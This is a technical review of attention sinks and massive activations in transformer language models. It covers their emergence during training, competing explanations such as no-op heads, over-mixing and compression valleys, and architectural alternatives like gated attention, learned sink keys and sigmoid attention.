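Gu and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more common. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened them, and with too little training data they disappeared while the model overfitted. Even Pythia-14M, with only 14 million parameters, has sinks. Later training to follow instructions changes little. The sink ratio stays at 99% in Llama 3 8B, though it drops from 97% to 88% in Mistral 7B.

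*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tracked the spikes over the course of training. In Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that end up largest at the sink are already the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Chance seems to determine which coordinates these are, since three training runs that differed only in their random seed had none of their top three in common. The gap between the leading coordinates and the rest develops more slowly and was still widening when training ended.

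Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, limits the size of the spikes. McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model with different amounts of weight decay. More decay made the spike peak earlier and lower, with the peak height roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient. With no decay, the spike did not peak during the run.

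The 7-billion-parameter models of Shangwen Sun and colleagues behaved similarly. Training without weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio from 46% to 34%. Doubling the training data raised the sink ratio and cut the largest activation to 1,848. So a larger spike doesn't mean more sinks. This makes sense because once a spike dominates its vector, making it larger hardly changes what the attention block receives after normalization.

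### Do sinks need massive activations?

In a trained Llama or Qwen model, the spike appears before most sinks do. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the sink originates from the spike rather than from softmax. In Qwen3-4B, they traced the spike to the feed-forward block of layer 7 and found strong sinks in the layers after it. In those layers, before attention, they masked the coordinates of the first token's vector that the learned scale enlarges most. This weakened the sink but did not remove it.

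Their own results give some reason for doubt. A sink already appears in layer 7, even though that layer's attention block runs before the feed-forward block that creates the spike. Shi and colleagues suggest that the first token's vector had settled into a fixed direction by then. If so, a fixed direction can produce a sink without an enormous value.

Li and colleagues put the origin earlier still, in the averaging that attention performs. An equal average of $n$ independent values has only $1/n$ of their variance. The first token averages nothing, so its attention output varies more across texts than that of any later token. They tested this at index 10 by moving the token's output $o$ away from the average output $\mu$:

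$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu).$$

The token received more attention as $\lambda$ increased. Multiplying $o$ by the same factor did not create a sink, and they conclude that the sink depends on variance. But variance is measured across many texts, and within one text the intervention only changes a vector. Multiplying all of $o$ also enlarges the part it shares with other tokens, so the two interventions leave $o$ pointing in different directions. The result may therefore show that direction matters, which would fit the account based on $s$.

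They also trained models of 152 million parameters that rescale every head's output to a standard length. This largely suppressed the sinks and lowered the validation loss from 2.78 to 2.74, and they attribute both to more even variance. Another possible explanation is that rescaling prevents a head from adding almost nothing by attending to a short value vector. A sink would then not work as a no-op, so training would be less likely to create one.

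These interventions on finished models show only what a particular model relies on, and a model trained differently might work without it. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalization.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
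| Extra output normalization, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| Each coordinate squashed separately (DynamicTanh) | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |

Normalizing a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream in one step, so a huge spike is hard to build. DynamicTanh instead limits each coordinate without dividing by the length of the whole vector, so a spike in one coordinate no longer shrinks the others.

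An activation of 520 is still large, so the first variant alone would not show that sinks can form without spikes. The other two are more convincing because they have many sinks, while their largest activations are only 92 and 153. The DynamicTanh model has the highest sink ratio of the four and still uses the first token as a sink, though it is unclear how it makes that token stand out. Perplexity is no worse in any variant, so the models lose nothing measurable without the spikes.

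A sink doesn't need the quadratic amplifier either. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block with more attention, the largest activation was smaller, at 637, and built up gradually over several layers, but the sink ratio rose to 74%.

Spikes can also occur with few sinks. One model was trained to predict only tokens preceded by at least about 1,000 others. Its largest activation was 38,470, but its sink ratio was just 13%. That ratio was measured on 64-token texts, which are much shorter than the contexts the model learned to predict from, so it may understate the sinks in longer texts.

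So sinks don't need massive activations. Softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to one looks more important, since Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models that used sigmoid attention without that requirement. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), which McClendon and colleagues summarize, proposes that sinks cause the massive activations in ordinary models. Many later tokens attend to a sink, so their gradients add up there during training. Normalization divides the gradient it passes back by the size of the vector, so a very large vector keeps the total small. In that paper's experiments, reducing the gradient through the value vectors by other means shrank the massive activations but left the sinks in place. McClendon and colleagues confirmed part of this account in their 51-million-parameter model, where the gradient at the sink varied inversely with the overall size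 of its vector. Removing the largest coordinate changed that size by only about 5%, so no single massive activation keeps the gradient small. On this account, massive activations are useful during training because of the sinks, even though they appear before the sinks when a trained model processes a text.

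## What does a sink do for a language model?

Massive activations may be a side effect of sinks, but that doesn't explain why training produces sinks. The simplest explanation is that attending to the sink acts as a no-op, as the BERT studies had already suggested for [SEP]. If so, a head should attend to the sink when it has nothing useful to add and elsewhere when it does.

### Heads that work on only some inputs

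*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) tested this on artificial text with a vocabulary of 64 characters. Each text starts with BOS. Most characters depend only on the previous one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger.

Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on this text. At a trigger, the head attends to the preceding character. Everywhere else it attends mostly to BOS, which has the shortest value vector. Without the head's output, the model could no longer copy, but it predicted the other characters as well as before. They call a head *active* on tokens where it adds a lot to the residual stream and *dormant* where it adds very little.

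Head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B (counting both from zero) behaves similarly. It attends to many different tokens on GitHub code, but to the first token on Wikipedia articles. Setting all its value vectors to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. This is stronger evidence than the attention maps, because the intervention removed the head's entire output, including whatever it reads from the sink. Guo and colleagues picked this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret. They report that many other heads also switch between these two states, under less obvious conditions.

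An even simpler case is a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In the paper's example sentence, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest.

### Why the sink's value vector shrinks

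In the artificial task, the model's errors were close to zero after 1,000 training steps. Yet attention to BOS kept growing long after that, and BOS's value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which BOS has a score of $\alpha$ and every other token has a score of 0. Once the feed-forward block predicts the next character correctly, anything the head adds is an error. When $\alpha$ is large, the content tokens' share of the attention is proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$. The loss from a small error grows with its square, so it is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$, and gradient descent increases $\alpha$ at a rate proportional to the same quantity:

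$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t .$$

The score therefore keeps growing, but more and more slowly. As BOS gets more weight, its value vector makes up more of the head's output, so training shrinks whatever part of that vector disturbs the predictions. Attending to BOS then does less harm to the predictions. Guo and colleagues call this *mutual reinforcement*.

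The value vector isn't exactly zero, because it also cancels the small contribution from content tokens. In the simplified model, this cancellation works for any $\alpha$, even a low one, so the theory alone doesn't require a sink. But the model assumes that every character occurs equally often in every text. In real texts the counts vary, and a fixed vector can't cancel a varying contribution. A high $\alpha$ keeps that contribution small, which may be why trained models have a high $\alpha$.

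OLMo-7B's published intermediate checkpoints show the same pattern. In layer 24, the value vectors of the sink tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the first token's score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves the others unchanged, the artificial task no longer produced a sink. Training a three-layer model with plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimizer left the sinks in place, but the first token's residual vector was no longer unusually long.

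### A task that requires a sink

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that one kind of head needs a sink. In the task, each input has BOS, one trigger at a random position and ordinary tokens with random content. The model must output the mean of all the tokens so far at the trigger, including the trigger but not BOS, and zero at every other position. The error is the largest distance between the output and the target at any position of any possible input.

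The first theorem covers a single layer with one softmax head. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every head with error at most $\eta$ gives BOS a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ at all non-trigger positions, on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of inputs. This makes BOS an ε-attention sink for all these queries under Fesser and colleagues' definition.

The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction. Let $V$ be the matrix that turns a token into its contribution to the output. BOS can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its own contribution is at most $\eta$. Now suppose that a non-trigger position gives an ordinary token $x$ a weight of at least $\gamma$. In a short text with only BOS, $x$ and the attending token, nothing else is large enough to cancel what $x$ contributes, so its weight times the length of $Vx$ is at most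 $4\eta$. Extra tokens can only lower a softmax weight, so the weight in the short text is also at least $\gamma$, which gives

$$\lVert Vx \rVert \le \frac{4\eta}{\gamma} .$$

Without a sink, this happens to a substantial share of all possible tokens, so the matrix must map many different tokens to almost zero. These include two tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ by a fixed amount in a single content coordinate. When each in turn sits between BOS and a trigger, the correct outputs at the trigger differ by $(z - z')/2$. But $Vz$ and $Vz'$ are both almost zero, so the head can change its output only by giving more or less weight to the trigger's own value vector, which moves the output along one fixed line. With at least two content coordinates, we can always choose $z$ and $z'$ so that their difference doesn't lie along this line.

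For example, let $\eta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, so that the crushed vectors are at most 0.04 long. If $z$ and $z'$ differ by 1, the targets differ by 0.5, and at least 0.35 of that is perpendicular to the trigger's line, but the head's outputs can differ by only about 0.08 in those directions.

The argument needs an extra step for tokens after the trigger. A trigger directly after BOS must output itself, so its value vector has to be long. Later tokens that must output zero must therefore give the trigger almost no weight. The rest of the argument is much the same.

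ReLU attention can solve the task by setting the score to 1 when the query is the trigger and the key is any token except BOS, and to 0 otherwise, then dividing each score by the number of tokens so far, not counting BOS. The division has to be part of the architecture, because ReLU attention can't compute an average by itself. The output is exactly the mean at the trigger and zero at every other position, where all the weights are zero, and BOS gets no attention. As predicted, models that Ran-Milo trained on sequences of 16 tokens put nearly all their attention on BOS under softmax and almost none under ReLU.

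### Where real models differ from the theorem

For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves much less. At least one layer must have a sink at some position that is neither BOS nor the trigger, but the theorem doesn't specify which layer or position.

The result is even weaker in practice because its proof multiplies attention weights across layers. Without a sink, the second token gives itself a weight of at least $\epsilon$ in each of $D$ layers, so its combined weight may be as low as $\epsilon^D$. This value replaces $\gamma$ in the argument. For 32 layers and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the argument works only if the error is below $10^{-32}$, and no trained model is that accurate. A different proof might give a better bound.

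The theorems also assume a model with one attention head per layer and no residual connections, normalization or feed-forward blocks. In a real model, a feed-forward block could subtract an unwanted output after the attention block has added it.

Two heads in a single layer are enough to avoid the sink if their value matrices are opposite and both map BOS to zero. At non-trigger positions, both heads spread their attention evenly, so their outputs cancel exactly. At the trigger, one head spreads its attention over everything except BOS, while the other attends only to BOS and adds nothing, so the output is the mean. BOS gets more than an even share of attention only at the trigger, and only from the second head.

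Layers with several heads can solve the task without sinks, but in Ran-Milo's trained model with two layers of two heads, every head had a strong sink. In a larger model, with four layers of four heads, most heads had sinks but at least one did not. Sinks are therefore probably the solution that training tends to find in these models. The single-head theorem still explains why a sink is useful, since it lets a softmax head switch off without help from other heads and keeps the content tokens' value vectors usable when the head is active.

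### Too much averaging

The no-op account explains how a head can do nothing, but not why the first token should be a sink in over 90% of a model's heads. Barbero and colleagues propose that deep networks need many inactive heads because attention would otherwise make tokens too similar, an effect called *over-mixing*.

Suppose three tokens hold the numbers 0, 6 and 12, and each layer replaces every number with the average of itself and those before it. After one layer the numbers are 0, 3 and 6. After two they are 0, 1.5 and 3, and after ten the largest difference is about 0.01. Real transformers also have residual connections and feed-forward blocks, which help keep tokens distinct, and Barbero and colleagues note that complete collapse really only occurs in linear models. A milder form can occur in real transformers. If a text ends with the same token twice, the final vectors of these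 two tokens become more alike as the text before them gets longer.

To measure mixing, they consider how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers. With $h$ for the residual stream, they prove that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{i=k_0,\,k_1,\,\dots,\,k_L=j}\;\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar A^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}} .$$

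Each term in the sum corresponds to a path the change can take; in each layer, it either moves to another token or stays where it is. $\bar A_{kl}$ is the total attention from token $k$ to token $l$ over all $H$ heads, plus $1/H$ if they are the same token, to account for the residual connection. The constant $C$ bounds how much any one layer can amplify a change.

A sink reduces the weight on most paths. If every token gives BOS 90% of its attention, only a tenth is left for the other tokens, and the weight on a path with three moves between them shrinks by a factor of 1,000. A change in a later token can't travel through BOS either, because BOS can't attend to the tokens after it.

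However, this is only an upper bound. The derivation leaves out normalization and treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model changing a token also changes its queries and keys. So the bound shows that sinks lower the limit on mixing, but not that mixing would be harmful without them.

One test of whether BOS keeps tokens distinct in Gemma 7B replaced "greatest" with "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. The change had a fairly small effect on the other tokens with BOS in place, but removing BOS made the effect much larger and spread attention more evenly. In a second test, with prompts asking for the sum of up to 1,000 numbers, the final vectors lay further from their average when BOS was present. This is weaker evidence, because that distance also increases when vectors get longer.

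### Depth, context length and data packing

Barbero and colleagues' own training experiments also show a more basic problem with the Gemma test. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, varying how they packed documents into training texts, including whether the model could attend across document boundaries. The sink ratios in the table are for the first token, with a threshold of 0.3.

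| Attention across documents | BOS in training | BOS at test | Sink ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | No | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Yes | Always first | Yes | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Yes | Always first | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No | None | No | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| No | Before each document | Yes | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| No | Before each document | No | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| No | Always first | Yes | 90.6% | 2.67 |
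| No | Always first | No | 0.0% | 7.78 |

A model trained only on sequences that begin with BOS stops working when BOS is missing. If Gemma was trained this way, the Shakespeare test compared a working model with a broken one, and the larger disturbance may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

Among the models that work, the sink ratio varies from 28% to 91% while the loss hardly changes. This is hard to reconcile with the over-mixing account, because models with far fewer sinks should mix more and perform worse. But other tokens may have served as sinks, which this measure wouldn't count, or there may be little risk of over-mixing in models this small.

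Experiments on context length give better support to the over-mixing account, which predicts more sinks in longer contexts because they contain more paths between tokens. Barbero and colleagues trained similar models on contexts of 128 to 2,048 tokens, with 5 billion training tokens each. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at the longer lengths, although all the models reached a similar loss. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict only from long contexts, and its low sink ratio seems to conflict with this result, but they measured it on short texts, which were a poor test for that model.

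Sinks are also more common in larger models. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the sink ratio was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. These models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, so the trend fits the prediction about depth. However, the number of heads also rises, from 1,024 to 16,128, and a model with more heads may have more that are irrelevant to any given text.

### Compression in the middle layers

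Sinks are usually strongest in the middle layers, where the token vectors also appear to become much less varied. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace both effects to massive activations. They stack the residual vectors of all tokens into a matrix and use an entropy to measure how evenly the vectors' total squared length is spread over different directions. This entropy is low when one direction dominates, and a *compression valley* is a run of middle layers where it is very low.

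A very long BOS vector is enough to produce such a valley. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $a$ the fraction of $R$ that lies along BOS's direction. The squared length along that direction is then $M + aR$, and the dominant direction must have at least as much, so its share $p_1$ satisfies

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + aR}{M + R} .$$

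If the BOS vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 other token vectors, at least 99.9% of the total squared length lies in one direction, however different the other vectors are. So the theorem does not show that the model has compressed the text. Attention and feed-forward blocks also work on a normalized copy of each token's vector, so a long BOS vector doesn't confine the others to fewer directions.

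In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the BOS vector grows, the entropy falls and sinks appear at about the same layer. The correlation between changes in the BOS vector's length and changes in the entropy averaged −0.9 across the models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also removed what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B adds to BOS. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink ratio in the affected layers dropped from 85–100% to zero.

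From this they build a theory with three phases. Early layers mix information broadly, though in some models this phase lasts only one layer. Middle layers use sinks to stop most of the mixing while they process a compressed representation. In roughly the last 15% of layers, the content tokens' vectors grow closer in length to the BOS token's vector, and more heads attend to the current or previous token.

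The theory fits their finding that different layers suit different tasks. Simple classifiers did best when trained on vectors from layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, while next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. But this shows only that useful features and compression occur in the same layers. The models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained without large spikes predicted text as well as the ordinary model, so next-word prediction doesn't seem to need the extreme compression that a spike causes.

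### Rescaling and reference frames

According to Ran-Milo's summary, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu et al., 2026) compares attention sinks with persistent large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. It argues that both work with normalization to rescale the remaining components, and that this keeps training stable.

A sink shrinks the weights of all content tokens by the same factor. Similarly, under RMSNorm, one huge coordinate shrinks all the other coordinates by the same factor. An outlier can therefore weaken a signal without changing its direction.

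If this account is right, large coordinates should shrink when they can no longer rescale the others. Shangwen Sun and colleagues' DynamicTanh model removes this kind of rescaling, and its largest activation was indeed far smaller. But it trained about as well as the ordinary model, so rescaling through large coordinates can't be essential for stable training in every architecture.

In *What Are You Sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) propose that sinks anchor a *reference frame*, a fixed point relative to which the model can place other tokens. According to Ran-Milo, they found that the pattern of anchors depends strongly on the architecture, especially on how the model encodes position. GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B give different results on repeated tokens, which is consistent with this finding, but the way sinks form already explains the difference.

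### Which observations separate the accounts?

Several of these accounts can be true together. A dormant head mixes nothing, so every no-op also limits over-mixing. Barbero and colleagues describe the apostrophe head as an approximate no-op, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues treat the sinks in middle layers as no-ops that stop mixing. Softmax produces a no-op by using a sink to shrink the weights on all content tokens, so the attention half of the rescaling account largely describes the same mechanism.

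The over-mixing and no-op accounts differ on when sinks should appear. Guo and colleagues and Ran-Milo both found strong sinks in single-layer models, where repeated averaging can't occur, so over-mixing isn't necessary for a sink. The no-op account doesn't obviously explain why language models trained on 128-token contexts have almost no sinks, since heads presumably have nothing to add for many tokens in short texts too.

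The accounts also differ on what the sink's value vector should look like. If the sink is a no-op, the vector needs to be short. If the sink limits over-mixing, the vector can be any length as long as it doesn't depend on the text, because a constant vector carries no disturbance from one token to another. If the sink is a reference frame, the vector might even need to be long for tokens to use the anchor through values, though the frame could also work through queries and keys alone. The short value vectors at BOS favour the no-op account, as does the Llama 2 head whose whole output could be removed on Wikipedia text with little effect.

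## Can language models be built without attention sinks?

If heads attend to the first token because softmax leaves them no other way to add nothing, a model that gives them another way shouldn't need a sink. Some researchers add a target outside the text for the unused attention, which moves the sink into the model's parameters. Others let a head's attention weights or output shrink to zero, which can remove the sink altogether.

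### An extra term in the denominator

The smallest change adds a constant to the softmax denominator. With $s_{ij}$ for the score of token $j$ and $b$ for a number that belongs to the head,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{e^{b} + \sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})} .$$

This has the same effect as adding a token with score $b$ and value zero. The weights on the real tokens then sum to less than one, and the remaining weight adds nothing to the output. Setting $b = 0$ adds 1 to the denominator, a version that Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, credits to a 2023 proposal by Evan Miller.

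Fixing $b$ at 0 has the drawback already seen in the model that Xiao and colleagues trained with an extra 1. A head that can attend to three tokens must score each at about −5 to leave 98% of its attention unused. If each head learns its own $b$, it can set $b$ to 5 and leave the three scores at 0.

The learned score works like a gate. Let $S_i$ be the sum of $\exp(s_{il})$ over the real tokens. Then

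$$A_{ij} = g_i\,\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{S_i}, \qquad g_i = \frac{S_i}{S_i + e^{b}} = \sigma(\log S_i - b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The head computes ordinary attention and multiplies the result by $g_i$, which is small when no token scores well. But $S_i$ also grows with the length of the text. With $b = 5$, three tokens that score 0 leave the gate 2% open, and 1,000 such tokens leave it 87% open.

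Wang trained models of 10 to 350 million parameters with and without a learned score. In the 124-million-parameter model, the first token received 6.0% of attention without the score and 0.5% with it. The first token's value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens without the score, and about as long as theirs with it.

The learned extra term took 31% of the attention, far more than the first token lost. Much of the difference seems to have come from other tokens with short value vectors. The ordinary model put 36% of its attention on the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors, while the model with the extra term put 20% there. Heads may therefore perform no-ops by attending to many unimportant tokens as well as the sink, and a sink ratio would not capture most of this attention.

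The improvement in loss was small. At 124 million parameters it was 0.005 nats, or about 0.5% lower perplexity. At 350 million it averaged 0.010 nats but ranged from 0.001 to 0.027 across the three training runs. The extra term's share of attention grew from 12% in the smallest model to 54% in the largest. Wang suggests that larger ordinary models get better at imitating a no-op with their sinks, so they gain less from a built-in one.

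OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned score in every head, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's post and the work of Xiao and colleagues. Wang found that the learned score takes 34% to 48% of the attention in gpt-oss-20b, and that the first token's value vector has an ordinary length. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found first-token sinks in the same model, mainly in the middle layers. They suggest that heads need a constant non-zero vector as well as a no-op, and that the learned score can't supply one because its value vector is always zero. This is still a hypothesis, but the first token's ordinary value vector fits it, since a head that attends to that token would receive a constant non-zero vector.

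### A learned key in each head

Gu and colleagues added a learned key $k^*$ to each head, alongside the keys of the real tokens. Its score, $q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d}$, varies with the query, so a head can attend to it strongly for some tokens and weakly for others. They compared several versions in models with about 60 million parameters. The table gives the sink ratios for the learned position and for the first token of the text.

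| Addition to the model | Sink ratio, learned position | Sink ratio, first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned token before every text | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value in each head | 72.8% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key with a value of zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only, added to the output | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

The sink moves entirely to the learned key, and about four times as many heads have a sink. A learned value alone changes almost nothing. So these models use the position for its key, and the position works just as well when it supplies no information.

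Gu and colleagues also gave the learned key a fixed, nonzero value vector. The sink ratio at the learned key was still 70.0% when the vector had a length of 1, but it fell to 44.4% at a length of 5 and to 1.5% at a length of 20, while the first token's ratio rose to 25.9%. The loss hardly changed. This is some of the clearest evidence for the no-op account, because the heads attend less to a sink when doing so adds more to their output.

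The models with a learned key had no massive activations, but the model with a learned token had them at that token. This makes sense because a learned token passes through every layer, and the layers have to turn it into a vector that produces the right keys. A learned key is a parameter, so it can take any value directly.

A learned key with a value of zero was enough to remove the sink from the first token in Gu and colleagues' models, so the lack of a value vector can't be the whole reason that gpt-oss-20b keeps its sinks. The difference in model size may matter, and so may the score, which is a fixed number for each head in gpt-oss but depends on the query when the key is learned.

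### Weights that can all be small

Neither method changes the rule that the weights sum to one, if we count the extra position. Gu and colleagues also dropped the rule by passing each score through a sigmoid and leaving out the division:

$$o_i = \sum_j \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j .$$

Three tokens that each score −10 now get weights of about 0.00005 instead of 1/3. A token's weight no longer depends on the other tokens' scores, so a head can give every token a weight near zero without a sink.

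In the 60-million-parameter models, the sink ratio fell from 18.2% to 0.4% and the loss from 3.73 to 3.70. Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their sum only to compute the ratio. When they put the division back into the model and kept the sigmoid, the ratio rose to 30.2%. This comparison isolates the cause well, because the two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights must sum to one.

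At 1 billion parameters, the ratio fell from 45.1% to 2.5% and massive activations disappeared, but the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10, which is about 3% more perplexity. Unnormalized attention also has a difficulty with long texts. A thousand tokens that score 0 get a weight of 0.5 each, or 500 in total, so the scores have to be much lower in a long text than in a short one to keep the output at a similar size.

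*Softpick*, by Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, keeps a denominator but lets individual weights reach zero:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{s_{ij}} - 1,\; 0)}{\sum_l \lvert e^{s_{il}} - 1 \rvert} .$$

A token with a negative score gets no weight but still adds to the denominator. If one token scores 1 and another −10, the first gets 63% of the weight and the second gets none. If every score is negative, the head outputs zero.

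*Softpick* (2025) reports that the kurtosis of the activations, a measure of how much extreme values dominate, fell from 33,510 to 340 in a model with 340 million parameters. The minimum and maximum activations shrank about tenfold. Only the last layer still had activations as large as the ordinary model's, probably because it has to produce the scores for the next word. Smaller extremes should make quantization easier, as they did for BERT in the experiments of Bondarenko and colleagues.

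### A gate on each head's output

All these methods change how a head computes its weights. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left softmax alone and gated each head's output, as Bondarenko and colleagues had done in smaller models. The gate acts before the output matrix:

$$\tilde o_i = \sigma(W_g\, x_i) \odot o_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalized vector of the token that the head is updating, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If three irrelevant tokens give a head an output of (2, 2), a gate value of 0.02 reduces it to (0.04, 0.04). The head in the worked example at the start got the same output by using a sink, but the gate does this without an extra position.

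They tried gates in five places in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 2.5 billion parameters per token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens. Gates on the queries, on the keys or after the output matrix hardly helped. A gate on the values lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.82, and a gate on the head's output lowered it to 5.76. The output gate added 201 million parameters, but adding 16 attention heads per layer added just as many and only lowered perplexity to 5.95.

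The next table shows what the gate needs to remove the sink. The last column is the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Output, one number per coordinate | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Output, one number per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Output, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
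| On the value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Output, same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Output, between 0.5 and 1 only | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

A gate that is the same for every input can't switch a head off for one token and on for the next, so the head still needs a sink. A gate shared across heads fails for a similar reason, because at any given token some heads should contribute to the output and others shouldn't. The gate must also be able to close, since the model kept almost all of its sink when the gate could never fall below 0.5. In the best version the average gate value was 0.116, so most of what the heads compute never reaches the residual stream.

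The gate on the values depends on the token that the head reads, not on the token that it updates. Wang shows why this isn't enough. Let $g_l$ be the gate on token $l$, and let $Z_i$ be the average of these gates, weighted by the head's attention. The head's output is then

$$o'_i = Z_i \sum_l w_{il}\, v_l, \qquad w_{il} = \frac{g_l A_{il}}{Z_i} .$$

The new weights $w_{il}$ sum to one, like ordinary attention weights, so the overall size of the output depends on $Z_i$. To make $Z_i$ small, the head has to attend to tokens whose gates are closed, and a sink is a convenient one. In Wang's 124-million-parameter model with such a gate, the first token still received 7.1% of the attention. Its value vector had an ordinary length, but its gate was closed.

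Shangwen Sun and colleagues found much the same in their 7-billion-parameter models. Gates computed from the token's current vector almost eliminated both sinks and spikes, with little effect on perplexity. Sinks stayed strong when gates were constant or depended only on the token's position or embedding. The embedding result suggests that a gate needs the context as well as the word to determine whether a head has anything to add. A single gate for all heads again left more sinks than separate gates did.

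The first token's 4.8% share of attention is still above the roughly 0.2% that an even spread would give it in texts of 4,096 tokens, the length Qiu and colleagues trained on, so a mild preference probably remains. In the layer where the ordinary model gave the first token 83% of its attention, the gated model gave it 4%.

### Where the gain comes from

Removing the sink can't account for most of the improvement in perplexity. The gate that stays above 0.5 keeps the sink and still gives almost half of the improvement, and the shared gate gives 85% of it with attention to the first token at 30.1%. The table therefore doesn't show that sinks hurt language models.

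Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of gating to non-linearity. An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. Normally only averaging happens between the two, so they act as a single matrix of limited rank. A non-linear step between them lets the head compute more. This explains why a gate after the output matrix doesn't help. It also fits their finding that normalizing each head's output, which adds almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.85.

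Wang attributes another part of the gain to filtering, in which a gate on the values blocks whatever is irrelevant to the head. To measure this, Wang added the gate to models that already had a no-op through a learned score. The extra gain was 0.004 nats at 10 million parameters, 0.005 at 124 million and 0.009 at 350 million. At the largest size, filtering helped about as much as the no-op, though the no-op's gain at that size is too uncertain for a firm comparison.

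The advantage also varies between models. In an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, Qiu and colleagues' gate lowered perplexity by only 0.8%, from 6.18 to 6.13. They had narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the parameter count the same. The gate adds less than 2% to the running time.

The gate also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model failed to train without the gate but reached a perplexity of 7.08 with it. At a lower rate that worked for both, perplexity was 7.36 without the gate and 7.10 with it, so most of the gain didn't depend on the higher rate. The stability probably comes from smaller activations rather than from the lack of a sink. In a similar experiment, normalizing each block's output also made the high rate usable, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that this kind of normalization shrinks the activation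 spikes but leaves the sinks in place.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, explain how a gate can shrink activations during training. The gradient that reaches the value vector of a sink token $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} A_{ts}\, \Gamma_t\, \delta_t ,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the gated output of token $t$, and $\Gamma_t$ multiplies each coordinate by that token's gate value. The gate shrinks each later token's contribution before it reaches the sink, even if the attention weights stay the same. That eases the build-up of gradients that may drive massive activations.

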